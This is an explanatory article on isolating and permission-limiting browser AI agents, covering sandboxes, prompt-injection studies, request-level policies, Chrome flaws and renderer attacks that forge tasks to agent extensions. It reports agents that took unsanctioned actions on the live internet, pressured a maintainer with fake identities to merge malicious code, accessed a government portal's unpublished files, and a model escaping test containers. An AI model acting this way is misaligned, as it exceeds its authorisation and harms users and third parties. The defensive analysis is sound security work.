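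The ranking is based on the Red Team's experience, and the guidance contains no counts of attacks tried or stopped. The ranking also needs some adjustment for browser agents. NVIDIA makes network limits mandatory but only recommends read limits, which suits a coding agent that can work with a handful of hosts. A general browser agent has to reach many more hosts, so an attacker has more ways to send out a stolen document, and limiting what the browser can read becomes more important. The case for a separate kernel is also stronger, because a browser runs untrusted scripts on almost every page.

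The guidance does not cover harm from inaccurate or manipulated output, which NVIDIA treats as the user's responsibility. For example, an unwanted order for a kettle would fall outside its scope.

### Shared kernels

Namespaces, filters, file restrictions and separate accounts all depend on the host's kernel. NVIDIA points out that Docker development containers and the common sandboxes for macOS, Windows and Linux also do, so a flaw in that kernel can expose the whole machine.

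SandboxEscapeBench is a March 2026 test of 18 deliberately weakened container setups. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could escape from all 18. The result doesn't show how a model would fare against a patched and carefully configured container, because every task included a known weakness. The model also started with a shell inside the container, usually with administrator rights, which is much more access than a hostile web page starts with.

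Marchand and colleagues nevertheless advise developers to treat ordinary Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a hypervisor as the bare minimum, with a container inside it to remove unnecessary privileges. That is stricter than NVIDIA's guidance, which recommends virtualization but doesn't require it. The stricter advice seems right for an agent that browses the open web, provided the inner container doesn't prevent the browser's own sandbox from working.

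### What runs outside the boundary

A virtual machine confines only the software inside it. Anthropic originally ran the whole Cowork agent in one, and no process outside could grant the agent an exception. But when the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork didn't work at all, so Anthropic moved the agent's main loop onto the user's computer and kept only code execution in the virtual machine. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still restricts the code that the agent runs.

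The loss may be larger for tasks that involve the web. An Anthropic support page lists web fetches and file access in the user's chosen folders among the functions that now run directly on the computer, under permissions that the application enforces. Screen control also happens outside the virtual machine, according to an Anthropic warning quoted by Pluto Security. Cowork therefore isolates its shell commands strongly but relies on tool-level limits for much of its contact with websites. Zed's sandbox covers the agent's terminal and fetch tools but not the editor itself or its extensions.

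Files can also carry an attack out of the sandbox after the agent has finished. Zed warns that an agent may change a project file that another program later runs outside the sandbox, and it advises users to review changes before that happens. A browser agent's downloads pose the same problem, because a file may do nothing inside the sandbox but cause harm when the user opens it on the host.

Strong isolation can also make an attack harder to notice. Many companies install software on employees' computers to detect intrusions. That software can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, and security teams have asked Anthropic why. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

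### What the operator passes inside

Whoever takes over a sandbox gets everything the operator has put in it. Cowork's virtual machine needs some access to the user's files, and in May 2026 Anthropic wrote that only the chosen workspace and a settings folder were mounted from the host. In July, The Hacker News reported that researchers at Accomplish AI had found a much broader mount, which let an agent in the local virtual machine read and write files across the user's Mac.

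Reports conflict on whether Anthropic fixed the problem. The Hacker News at one point calls it patched, but also reports that Anthropic closed the researchers' report without issuing a fix. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* mentions no direct fix. The word "patched" may refer to the repair of a Linux flaw involved in the finding, which TechRadar dates to mid-June, or to the move to running newer versions of Cowork in the cloud by default. The Hacker News and The Next Web say people who choose to run Cowork locally remain exposed.

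Neither outlet reports that Anthropic narrowed the mount. Fixing one Linux flaw wouldn't remove that weakness, since the researchers expect similar flaws to keep appearing. They recommend sharing only the folders the user has connected, or at least making the wider mount read-only. Anthropic had already noted that only two of the virtual machine's six main isolation mechanisms were enforced outside the machine's own kernel and would still work if an attacker took over that kernel. Leaving a folder out of a virtual machine therefore protects it better than hiding it inside.

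Stored credentials also need to stay outside the sandbox. Cowork keeps them on the host and gives the virtual machine a limited token for each session, which Anthropic can revoke separately. NVIDIA similarly recommends that a separate service issue short-lived credentials when a task needs them. If the user's main password never enters the sandbox, an attacker who takes over the sandbox can't copy it from there.

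An isolated browser still needs whatever logins its task requires. To put a kettle in the user's basket, the shopping agent needs a browser that holds a logged-in session with the shop. The operator can limit what else is exposed by using a fresh browser profile with no other logins, keeping the user's documents off the virtual machine and deleting the machine afterwards. But during the task, code that takes over the browser can use the shop session, even if it never reaches the host.

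## The case that the harm lies on the website

A third group would put the boundary around the user's account on the website. If the agent orders the kettle, the order is stored in the shop's database, on a machine that neither the user nor the agent's developer runs. Posting to a forum or deleting a customer record likewise changes data on someone else's server. An allowlist has to include the shop, or the agent can't do the errand, and a container passes the order along as ordinary encrypted traffic. On this view, the important limits are on particular actions, such as placing an order or changing a delivery address.

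An allowlist and a container also can't undo the harm. Deleting the virtual machine after each task removes any malicious program left inside it, but the order remains. The user has to ask the shop to cancel it, and by then the shop may have sent the kettle. AISI had to make this kind of request in the summer of 2026, after agents it was testing left material on GitHub. According to its *Incident Report*, staff worked with GitHub to remove the material and notify the people an agent had contacted.

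The argument applies only to the sites the agent has to use and the tools it needs there. An allowlist prevents harm on every site it leaves out, and an agent without a *click* tool can't easily buy anything.

### The confused deputy

Security researchers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that does harm with authority it legitimately holds. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. To collect usage statistics, Tymshare let its compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, write files in the compiler's directory. Customers who used the compiler could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer gave the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in that directory. The customer had no right to change the file, but the compiler did, and it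 overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects them. The compiler couldn't be barred from writing in other directories, because customers had good reasons to send output there. Barring it only from the billing file would have left other sensitive files in the same directory exposed. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from both the customer and the company, with no way to specify which it was using for a given file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two kinds of authority. The rules also gained exceptions, and when Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

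The shopping agent is in the same position as the compiler. It takes a task from the user and reads text from the forum, and the browser attaches the user's session to every request the agent sends to the shop, whatever prompted it. The agent has no way to mark which requests are part of the user's task and which a stranger suggested.

Hardy's remedy was the *capability*, a reference that identifies a file and grants access to it. The compiler would have its own capability for the statistics file and would receive another from the customer for the output, so a file name alone would not grant access. PORTICO's handles work similarly for coding agents. On the web, the equivalent would be a token from the shop that only permits adding items to one basket. Shops usually issue a session that covers the whole account, so this remedy needs the website's cooperation.

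The comparison with Tymshare's compiler is limited because an agent can also be wrong about what its user wants. The compiler did exactly what its code specified, so a better way of passing authority would have saved the billing records. But an agent with a valid token may still put the wrong kettle in the basket.

### Different causes, the same request

An agent may place an unwanted order for several reasons. It may follow an instruction in a forum post to buy the kettle. It may mistake "buy now" for the basket button. Or it may understand both the page and the request, notice that the kettle is almost sold out, and buy it so that the user doesn't miss it. In that last case, the agent has exceeded its instructions in pursuit of the task, without anyone misleading it.

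The shop's server receives the same request whatever the cause: an order for one kettle, from a real browser, with a valid session. A defence against one cause doesn't address the others. For instance, a classifier that scans pages for hostile text won't catch an agent that presses the wrong button by mistake. A limit on placing orders works in all these cases because it doesn't depend on the reason for the order.

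In two cases from 2026, agents took unauthorised actions while pursuing a task. AISI reported in August that agents in a cybersecurity exercise had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, mainly because they kept looking for ways to solve the challenge. In June, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

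AISI's count doesn't measure how often ordinary products misbehave, because AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the model developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, though agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so they aren't 19 independent failures. No agent tried to break out of its virtual machine, and none needed to, because the people and projects they targeted were on the open internet.

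In the Australian case, OpenAI said its models were looking up answers for an internal evaluation and "took actions we did not intend" (ITPro, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*). The agent saw unpublished aggregate statistics and internal file names. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records.

### Attacks through page content

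Researchers have studied injected instructions more than the other causes. *Mind the Web*, published in June 2025, tested four agents on City-Explorer, a travel site built for the study where visitors could leave comments. The researchers planted instructions in the comments and asked the agents to do harmless jobs such as summarising a page. The instructions presented the attacker's goal as a useful step in the job, for example by claiming that a fuller version of the page was available elsewhere. The paper defines nine types of attack, including switching on the user's camera, stealing files, publishing posts and trapping the agent in an endless loop.

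The researchers measured success rates on Browser Use, with 20 trials for each combination of attack and model. Attacks that redirected the agent or disrupted its work succeeded in 90 to 100 percent of trials, and attacks that stole files or posted to social media succeeded in 80 to 100 percent. For the more complex attacks, the researchers sometimes reworded the text to suit a particular model, so the figures apply to an attacker who has been able to practise.

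The study also lists theft of local files as a threat only to agents that run on the user's own computer. OpenAI's Operator ran its browser remotely, in an environment isolated from that computer, so it had no local files to steal. This isolation did not prevent harm on a website. When a user who was logged in to City-Explorer asked Operator for a summary, it posted an embarrassing comment from the user's account.

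Later attack success rates are much lower. In December 2025, Meng and colleagues reported rerunning WASP, a benchmark of injection attacks on web agents. The attacks reached their final goal in fewer than 17 percent of cases with OpenAI's o1 and fewer than 7 percent with each of four other models. One of the four, GPT-4o, was also tested in the 2025 study, so better models can't be the whole explanation. The attacks differ more than the models do, since WASP uses fixed text and the City-Explorer researchers adjusted theirs. Meng and colleagues consider WASP too weak to test a defence properly. All of these models are now old, so operators can't infer from either set of figures what to expect from a current agent.

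### Reading is not always harmless

An agent that only reads pages can't do most of this damage, but it can do some. The HTTP standard, which defines how browsers and web servers communicate, classes the GET requests that fetch pages as "safe", meaning that the sender isn't asking the server to change anything. Web developers are expected to follow this convention, but the protocol doesn't enforce it, and some servers do change records when they receive a GET request. Opening a link may confirm an email address, cancel a subscription or log the user out.

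If the shop's developers had built their basket this way, a forum post could contain a link that adds a second kettle. If an agent opened the link, its application would detect only a page load. A rule that permits only GET requests, like the one OpenAI set for its 2023 browsing plugin, wouldn't stop the link from adding the kettle. A ban on clicking and typing, like the one Chrome's design applies to read-only origins, wouldn't stop it either, because the browser still has to load the page.

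Blocking every other method would still let some harmful requests through, and it would also block harmless ones, such as searches on sites that run them with POST, the usual method for submitting data. An operator who wants a read-only agent would do better to keep its browser logged out, because without a session a link usually can't change anything in the user's account. The exception is a link whose address contains a secret that identifies the user, as many unsubscribe links do.

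### Rules on requests instead of clicks

ceLLMate, a Chrome extension built by Meng and colleagues, is the most developed attempt to base rules on what happens on a website. They argue that rules allowing clicks only at certain points on the screen fail because a different page or screen resolution will put a different button there. Rules on navigation fail because an agent can reach a page in too many ways to list, as the detour through DuckDuckGo to Hacker News showed.

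However the agent gets there, the browser normally has to send the website a request before anything changes on it. A site also tends to use the same request for the same action. ceLLMate therefore checks requests, using a list called an *agent sitemap* that the site's developers or a trusted third party write. Each entry identifies a request by its method, its address and, where necessary, its contents, and gives it a name. Their example for Amazon has these three entries, among others:

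| Request | Named action |
|---|---|
| GET, to the page that displays the cart | ViewCart |
| POST, to the cart's address | UpdateCart |
| POST, to the checkout address that submits an order | PlaceOrder |

A policy then allows an action, denies it or allows it on a condition. For the kettle errand, it would allow ViewCart and UpdateCart but not PlaceOrder. ceLLMate would block the resulting request whether the agent pressed "buy now" with the pointer or the keyboard. The sitemap can also cover GET requests that change something, if its author knows about them and lists them under a suitable name.

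Rules with conditions, such as a $50 spending limit, take more work to enforce. ceLLMate needs the total price, which Amazon shows on the checkout page but doesn't include in the order request. The extension has to read and store the total beforehand, because the page is gone by the time the browser sends the order. If the agent changed the quantity and ordered immediately, the stored total could be out of date, so a small proxy slows down actions that come too quickly. The agent could also stay under the limit by placing two $49 orders. To prevent that, ceLLMate can count orders and block any beyond the number the user has set.

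Few users would write such policies for every errand, so ceLLMate has a language model choose them. The model predicts which websites the task requires. For each site, it picks the smallest sufficient set of ready-made policies and fills in values such as a spending limit. It receives only the user's request and the policies' descriptions, so text on a web page can't influence the choice. The user reviews the result in a dialog and can change it. After that, the permissions stay fixed unless the user updates them. If the request doesn't name any websites, ceLLMate grants no access, so the user who wants a kettle would have to name both the forum and the shop.

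### How ceLLMate performed

Meng and colleagues tested ceLLMate's enforcement on GitLab, a code-hosting site, using two WASP tasks, commenting on an issue and upvoting it. Because WASP's attacks were weak, the researchers assumed the attacker already had complete control of the agent. They wrote 12 scripts that carried out the attacker's actions directly, one for each of WASP's attack goals on GitLab. ceLLMate blocked all 12 scripts, whose goals included deleting projects and stealing access tokens.

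The design made this outcome likely, since each goal required an action that the policy didn't allow. Still, the test shows that the extension keeps working when an attacker fully controls the agent and the model's own caution would offer no protection. The test doesn't cover harm through permitted actions. The policy let the agent comment on issues, and ceLLMate doesn't check what a comment contains. WASP's remaining attacks take place on Reddit and mostly involve phishing and harassment through ordinary comments, so Meng and colleagues left them out. They acknowledge that no permission system can prevent misuse of an action it allows, unless someone writes a more specific rule.

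A separate test of how well models choose policies used 209 tasks on shopping, travel and code-hosting sites. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each chose exactly the right set of policies in more than 94 percent of the tasks in every category. Filling in values was harder. On 32 shopping tasks that called for a value such as a price limit, the models got both the policies and the values right 81 to 97 percent of the time.

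If the model leaves out a necessary policy, the agent gets stuck, but if it adds an unnecessary one, the agent can do something the task didn't call for. Meng and colleagues give examples of both errors, and of a model that confused a wish list with a shopping cart, but they don't report how often each occurred. The user's review might catch an extra permission, though nobody tested whether users would notice one. The researchers had rewritten the tasks to make them specific, so vaguer requests from real users would probably produce more errors.

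ceLLMate's checks take little time. A sequence of 11 page loads on GitLab took 13.93 seconds without ceLLMate, 7.25 percent longer with a sitemap of 100 entries, and 15 percent longer with 300 entries. GitLab documents about 190 functions that a sitemap might list. An agent usually spends far longer waiting for its model, so a user would hardly notice the delay.

ceLLMate's assumptions are a more serious limitation than its speed. Besides a trusted browser, it requires that no other extension interferes with the browser's requests. It doesn't track where data came from. If the agent copies the user's home address from the shop into a forum post, ceLLMate checks only whether the agent may post on the forum. It also doesn't check WebSockets, a type of connection that many sites use for live updates, because each site encodes those messages in its own way.

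Above all, someone has to write the sitemaps. Meng and colleagues wrote one by hand for 51 GitLab functions. GitLab was a convenient choice because its source code is open and already links each address to an action. Where a sitemap is wrong or incomplete, the agent has only the protection it had before. Meng and colleagues expect websites to write sitemaps to protect their users, much as sites already publish other security settings.

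Meng and colleagues doubt that a rival to sitemaps, in which websites would offer agents purpose-built tools, will arrive soon, because most websites took about two decades to adopt encrypted connections. Sitemaps could spread just as slowly, but outsiders can write them without waiting for the site, as volunteers already do with the lists that ad blockers use.

### Narrower accounts, spending limits and drafts

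A user or an operator can also limit the account instead of the browser. In response to the attacks reported in *Mind the Web*, the developers of Browser Use said that protection needs several layers, including lists of permitted sites and accounts with limited privileges. The user who wants a kettle could give the agent a second shop account with no saved card, address or past orders. The agent could fill the basket, but it would have no card to pay with and no address to leak. The user would then have to find the same kettle from their own account, which is less convenient.

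Accounts with narrow permissions work better for business software than for online shops. An administrator can often create a login that may add customer records but not delete them. The server will then block a deletion whether the agent tried it because of a planted instruction, a mistake or an attempt to do more than it was asked. But users can restrict an account only in the ways the website allows, and shops rarely offer a login that can fill a basket but not check out.

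A spending limit doesn't need the shop's help. If the agent's account holds only a prepaid card with forty dollars on it, the card's issuer will decline anything more expensive. ceLLMate's limit is more flexible because it can apply to a single task, but unlike the issuer's, it depends on the browser. Neither limit prevents a cheap unwanted order or a harm that involves no spending, such as a humiliating post. The study's researchers also suggest capping the number of actions per task, but they concede that such a cap may not stop a single damaging action.

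Drafts are better suited to actions whose harm depends on their content. If an agent can write an email but not send it, the user decides whether to send it after seeing the finished text instead of a short description. Software projects on GitHub already work similarly, since outsiders propose changes and a maintainer decides whether to accept them. In the most serious case AISI reported, an agent proposed malicious code to a public project, and a human maintainer recognised and rejected it.

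The draft stage worked, but only narrowly. The agent had created fake identities to pressure the maintainer, and AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance stopped it from succeeding. The agent also sent messages and files directly to real people, which requiring approval for code changes does not prevent.

### Asking the user

Confirmation leaves the decision to the user, the one person who knows whether the order was wanted. The 93 percent approval rate among Claude Code's users is consistent with Vardanyan's worry that people approve such requests out of habit, but doesn't prove it, because most of the requests may have been reasonable. People may also read a request to spend money more carefully than one to run a command. To measure habit directly, researchers would have to mix harmful requests with ordinary ones and count how many people approved the harmful ones.

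Confirmation can also fail because the agent doesn't ask for it. Operator usually asked for approval before submitting anything. In the City-Explorer test, the user told it to handle the summary "end-to-end" while they went for coffee, and it posted the planted comment without asking. The researchers found it much harder to get Operator to post a comment without that wording, which evidently led the model to treat the comment as part of the task.

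This weakness comes from letting the model decide when to ask the user. *Mind the Web* notes that an agent is more likely to ask before an obviously dangerous step, such as switching on a camera, than before one that seems to belong to the task. If program code asks the user before every PlaceOrder request, the user's phrasing and the page's text can't prevent the question. The code could skip the question for basket changes, so that users pay attention to the few questions they get. It should also display the price and delivery address from the order itself, since a misled agent may describe the order wrongly.

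### Permissions on the server

A permission that the website's server enforces still applies if a page takes over the browser. The attacker's code can then skip the checks in the browser, including ceLLMate's rules, and any confirmation dialog on the user's machine. But to buy something, it still has to send the order to the shop's server, which can refuse orders from an account that isn't allowed to place them.

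Such permissions depend on the website's own security. The Medicare portal was supposed to keep outsiders from its unpublished files, but the agent reached them. According to Cyprus Mail, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters that the government learned of the breach only when OpenAI notified it on September 10. He said investigators would examine why the government's own systems had missed it. A user can't inspect or repair a website's permissions, and an agent's developer usually can't either.

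Websites also can't easily treat agents differently from people, because an agent's requests look like its user's. *Mind the Web* proposes a standard label for requests from agents. A shop could then ask for the password again before accepting an agent's order, or hold an agent's review for moderation. Agent developers, browser makers and websites would all have to agree on the label. The shop would also depend on the agent's software to attach it, and an attacker whose code had taken over the browser could leave it off.

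## How exposed the browser engine is

Chrome's origin lists and ceLLMate's request rules work only if no web page has taken over the browser. If takeovers almost never happen, an operator could reasonably accept the risk and not run a virtual machine, but if they happen fairly easily, checks in the application aren't enough. People who want limits on tools and people who want isolated processes disagree first of all about how likely a takeover is.

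### What a page has to break through

Chromium splits its work across several processes so that a flaw in one doesn't expose everything. The *browser process* has the most power. It manages the window, files and network connections, and relays messages between the other processes. The renderers have very little power, because the browser's own sandbox keeps them from opening files or starting programs. A renderer that needs something from outside the sandbox has to send a message to the browser process, which checks the request before acting on it.

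Since 2018, Chrome has also put different websites in different renderers, which is called *site isolation*. Without it, code that takes over a renderer could find another site's data in the same memory. *Site Isolation is Dead* (Lee, Keum and colleagues, 2026; not the team that studied WebMCP) credits the change with neutralising 94 flaws reported between 2014 and 2018, while increasing memory use by 9 to 13 percent. A *site* here means a registered domain and everything under it, which is broader than an origin, so a shop and its customer forum on the same domain may share a renderer. In 2022, an attack called Spook.js exploited this to read memory across pages on one domain.

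An attacker therefore normally needs two flaws to get from a web page to the user's machine. The first is in the engine and lets the page's code run freely inside its renderer. The second is a *sandbox escape*, which lets confined code act outside its process. The first step can take more than one flaw, because V8, Chromium's JavaScript engine, has an internal barrier meant to keep memory errors from spreading through the renderer. This barrier, called the V8 sandbox, is separate from the browser's own sandbox.

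| Where the attacker's code runs | What it can reach |
|---|---|
| In the page, as an ordinary script | The page's own site, and the text that the agent reads there |
| Freely in the renderer, after an engine flaw | The user's session on that site, and any messages the renderer is able to send, including messages to the agent's software |
| In the browser process, after a sandbox escape | Every session in the browser, and every file and host that the operating system leaves open to it |
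| On the host, after a further escape from a container or virtual machine | Whatever the user's account on the host can reach |

In the kettle errand, suppose the user is logged in to both sites and a forum page carries the attacker's code. If the code exploits a flaw in the engine, it can read the user's private messages on the forum and post in their name. The shop's pages run in another renderer, so the address saved there should still be safe. If the code also escapes the sandbox, the attacker can use the shop session and open any documents the operating system lets the browser open. Running the whole browser in a virtual machine would protect the documents, but not the forum account or the shop session.

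### The case for trusting the engine

Someone reading the news in a browser runs scripts from dozens of companies they have never heard of, and browser developers have long assumed that some of those scripts are hostile. An agent that opens the same pages runs the same scripts. The browser can therefore be seen as a sandbox already, and probably a better one than most operators could build themselves.

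In January 2026, Paul Kinlan, a developer advocate for the web platform at Google, proposed using the browser as the sandbox for a coding agent, an idea that Simon Willison shared on his weblog. An agent that ran as a web page would have to obey the rules for web pages, so it couldn't run commands on the computer or read files that the user hadn't opened to it. The user would get this protection without installing a container or a virtual machine.

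Kinlan's proposal protects the machine from the agent's code. It offers less protection when the agent visits other people's websites, because any hostile code on those sites loads in the same browser that holds the user's logins. Only the browser engine and the browser's own sandbox would protect the user's files, so an attacker who exploited a flaw in each could reach them.

Those barriers get an unusual amount of testing. Google runs *fuzzers*, programs that feed the browser huge amounts of odd input to make it fail, and pays outsiders who report vulnerabilities. *Stronger with every update* (2026), a July post by the Chrome security team, describes newer tools that use AI models to scan code changes every day. In May 2026 these tools kept more than 20 vulnerabilities out of the released browser. When a flaw gets through, Google needs a day or two to assess it, fix it, and test and release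 the update. Chrome has downloaded updates in the background since 2008.

Sandbox escapes are also expensive. According to the security vendor OX Security, Chrome's reward programme paid $250,000 for one in 2025, even though the report didn't include a complete attack. An attacker who knows of an unpublished escape has a good reason to save it for a valuable target, because each use risks exposing it.

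Engine flaws are more common. Lee and colleagues counted 295 published Chrome vulnerabilities between January 2023 and December 2025. On average, at least one flaw every two months allowed an attacker to run code in a renderer. At that rate, a browser six months out of date lacks the fixes for about three such flaws. An operator can't use these counts to estimate how often an agent will open a page that exploits a flaw, because they don't measure attacks. But they do suggest that the reassuring case depends heavily on the browser being up to date and its own sandbox being on.

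### A thousand fixes in two versions

The number of known flaws rose sharply in 2026. Google reports that Chrome 149 and 150 together contained 1,072 security fixes, more than the previous 23 versions combined. SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace* reports more than 1,800 fixes in 2026 by late July, including 370 in the newest release.

The increase comes from a system Google built in early 2026, in which its Gemini model searches for vulnerabilities across Chrome's code. The system can now use other companies' models too. It draws on a record of Chrome's past flaws and code changes, and uses a second model to critique the first one's findings. It goes over the same code several times, because one pass may find flaws that another missed. Outsiders were evidently searching harder as well, since by March Google had received more bug reports than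 in all of 2025.

One of the flaws Google's system found was a sandbox escape that had been in the code for more than 13 years. An attacker who controlled a renderer could use it to make the browser process read local files, so it was the second of the two flaws an attacker needs. SecurityWeek gives its severity score as 9.8 out of 10. Google doesn't report that anyone ever used it.

The number of fixes in a release depends on how hard people searched as well as on how many flaws there were to find, so a rise in fixes doesn't mean that the browser has become weaker. The 13-year-old flaw was just as dangerous before anyone found it, and Chrome is safer now that it is gone. Google makes the same argument, writing that the increase is "not a sign of failure".

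The argument is sound, though Google has an interest in making it. But if better tools could find over a thousand flaws in a few months, earlier versions were much more exposed than anyone could tell from their bug counts. Nobody knows how many flaws remain. The flaws found also vary widely in severity, and an attacker could probably use only a small share of them to take over a renderer, let alone escape from it.

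Publishing a fix can make outdated browsers easier to attack. Chromium's source code is public, so an attacker can study a fix, work out the flaw it corrects, and attack browsers that don't have the update yet. Google says an ordinary fix takes weeks to get from the public code to the version most people use. This delay is part of the *patch gap*, the time between a fix becoming public and its installation on the affected machines. An operator whose agent still runs Chrome 148 is missing most or all of the 1,072 fixes in the next two versions, all of which attackers can read. Google expects attacks on recently fixed flaws to come faster because AI can help attackers study the fixes.

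Google is trying to shorten the gap at several points. It already moves serious fixes straight into the current release. It is changing to a new major version every two weeks with weekly security updates, and is trying out two security updates a week. A released update still doesn't take effect until the user restarts Chrome, which can take longer than all the earlier steps. Google is therefore working on a way to replace renderers and other helper processes while the browser is running. Since version 150, Chrome on a Mac also restarts by itself if it has an update waiting and no windows open.

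In the long run, Google wants to prevent whole types of flaw. Most of Chromium is written in C++, a programming language in which a mistake can let a program use memory it shouldn't. Google is adding checks for such mistakes and rewriting the most error-prone parts in Rust, a language that prevents most such mistakes. It expects the checks to bring diminishing benefits within a few years, and much of the rewriting remains to be done. Chrome also ships about 1,700 components from other projects, each with its own flaws and updates. Operators can therefore expect the engine to need frequent patches for years.

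These plans mainly help people whose browser updates itself. Many agents use a copy of Chromium built into another program, which gets fixes only when that program's developer releases a new version. In August 2025 OX Security found that Cursor and Windsurf, two code editors with AI agents, were still on Chromium 132, although the fix for the $250,000 sandbox escape had come out in version 136. Even users who kept these editors up to date were therefore exposed. Microsoft had already updated its Edge browser and VS Code editor.

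### Old browsers with the sandbox off

Some AI companies run their browsers on servers, where the two conditions for trusting the engine often fail. *AI Web Crawler Security White Paper* (Li and Wang, February 2026) describes tests by Tencent's Xuanwu Lab on AI products that open web pages on the vendor's own machines. In several products, the researchers ran their code outside the browser's own sandbox, and the paper describes four cases. The affected products had more than a billion users between them.

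| Product feature | How the hostile page got in | Browser version | Browser's own sandbox | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI search with an allowlist | An allowed site redirected the browser to it | Chrome 120 | Off | Control of the server |
| Screenshot service with an allowlist | Another feature had put the page's content on the product's own domain | An older version, number not given | Apparently on | Access to the cloud provider's metadata service |
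| Chat feature that opens web addresses | A filter meant to remove scripts missed some | Chrome 121 | Not stated | Control of the server |
| Hidden indexing crawler | The crawler opened an address that the visible product had refused | Chrome 122 | Off | Control of the server |

All three takeovers used published flaws that Google had already fixed. Li and Wang don't give dates for the product tests, but Chrome 143 was the newest version when they measured the speed of their own defence, so the products' browsers may have been more than twenty versions out of date. Because the browser's own sandbox was off, an engine flaw was enough to take control of the server, without the sandbox escape that makes attacks on ordinary users so difficult.

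The researchers also ran code in the screenshot service's browser, but they could not read a particular system file and inferred from this that the sandbox was on. They did not report taking over the server, but they did reach the metadata service, an internal address from which cloud machines can often obtain credentials. The browser's sandbox seems to have protected the machine but did not restrict its access to the surrounding network. Egress control is the layer that would have restricted that access.

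In the first two cases, the product had an allowlist that failed to keep the hostile page out. One involved a redirect, which is a general weakness of allowlists, and in the other the page was on a permitted domain. The fourth case shows the risk of checking only one route. The search product refused the researchers' address when they entered it, but three days later a background crawler that users never see fetched it without that check.

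Li and Wang chose these cases as representative and don't name the products or say how many others withstood attack, so an operator can't use the cases to estimate how common the problem is among AI products. Xuanwu Lab also publishes SEChrome, a program that protects server browsers, which gives it a reason to stress the danger. Still, the cases show that large products ran browsers in this condition, and Li and Wang say they found badly configured sandboxes and slow updates at multiple vendors.

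Some teams keep an old browser version because they have tested it for a long time and worry that a newer one will display pages differently. Teams usually turn off the sandbox because they run Chrome in a container. On Linux, the sandbox relies on namespaces and system-call filters, and Chrome won't start if the container doesn't permit these. Turning the sandbox off gets Chrome running again in a minute without visibly breaking anything. Li and Wang call this extremely dangerous and advise teams to fix the container's configuration instead.

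Some container platforms deliberately withhold the permissions needed to fix the configuration, because those permissions make it easier for code to escape the container. An operator may therefore have to choose between a strong browser sandbox and a strong container. METR's solution of running Chromium on gVisor keeps both. If that isn't possible, running a container with the extra permissions inside a virtual machine seems better than running a browser with no sandbox, because an attacker who escaped the container would still be inside the virtual machine.

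An automation library such as Playwright or Puppeteer may start Chromium with the sandbox off, depending on the library, its version, and the launch settings that a developer or a ready-made container image adds. Operators can check reliably by inspecting the running browser. Li and Wang's checklist for security teams asks for this check everywhere the company runs a browser, including screenshot services and crawlers, which people tend to forget.

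An operator can also switch off parts of the engine that an agent doesn't need. Li and Wang attribute about 16 percent of Chrome's high-severity flaws from 2023 to 2025 to graphics acceleration and about 23 percent to V8's *just-in-time compiler*, which speeds up scripts by translating them into machine code as they run. Switching off both would protect against nearly 40 percent of the flaws, but not the rest. Pages would run more slowly and some might not work, though a shopping agent could probably still do its job.

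Li and Wang conclude that a browser run by an AI product on a company's server could be valuable enough for attackers to use a zero-day exploit on it, which would work even if the browser were fully updated. Such a browser may handle requests from many users at once and share a network with the company's databases. An attacker who controls it can alter what the AI reads for all of those users, or look for a way further into the network.

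The likelihood of a takeover therefore differs greatly between operators. If an operator runs a current Chrome with its sandbox on, an attacker needs at least two unpublished flaws or must strike within the patch gap. If the browser is two years old and its sandbox is off, an attacker with a published flaw can take over the machine. Isolation around the browser is essential in that case, and updating the browser is even more urgent. Takeovers of a current, sandboxed Chrome are rare, but isolation is still worthwhile if the machine holds anything valuable.

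### An attack that needs only one flaw

An attacker may be able to do serious harm through a browser agent without a sandbox escape. Lee and colleagues examined two open-source agentic browsers, BrowserOS and Vibe, and seven extensions that add an agent to Chrome. They assumed an attacker who runs a website, gets the agent to visit it, and can already exploit a flaw to run code in that page's renderer, but has no sandbox escape. Because the study assumes the renderer flaw, it can show what an attacker could do with it but not how likely such a flaw is.

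All nine products keep the agent's main program separate from the renderers. In a typical extension, the user types an instruction into a panel, which sends it as a message to a *background script*. That script contacts the language model and carries out the task. The extension also places a small helper script in each web page to read and operate the page. The helper has to run in the page's renderer, and it can also send messages to the background script.

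Code that has taken over the renderer controls everything in that process, so it can use the helper's message channel, which ordinary scripts on the page can't. Lee and colleagues found that the background scripts didn't check whether an instruction had come from the user's panel, so their attack code could send the agent a new task, and the agent would accept it as if the user had typed it.

The tests used Chromium 130, an old version with known flaws. In eight of the nine products, the attack got the agent to read content from other websites. In BrowserOS and two extensions, Nanobrowser and Eko, it could also make the agent open addresses, click buttons and type text. In one demonstration, BrowserOS opened a test copy of an academic paper submission system where the victim was logged in, and sent the abstract of the victim's paper to the attacker's server. In another, Nanobrowser wrote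 a phishing email based on the victim's earlier conversations and sent it from the victim's Gmail account.

A second attack targeted stored data. By default, the browser process gives an extension's helper script access to the extension's storage, and the process couldn't distinguish forged requests from real ones. In seven of the products, the researchers obtained the key that the user's software uses to pay for a language model. In five, they could read the user's past conversations with the agent directly from storage.

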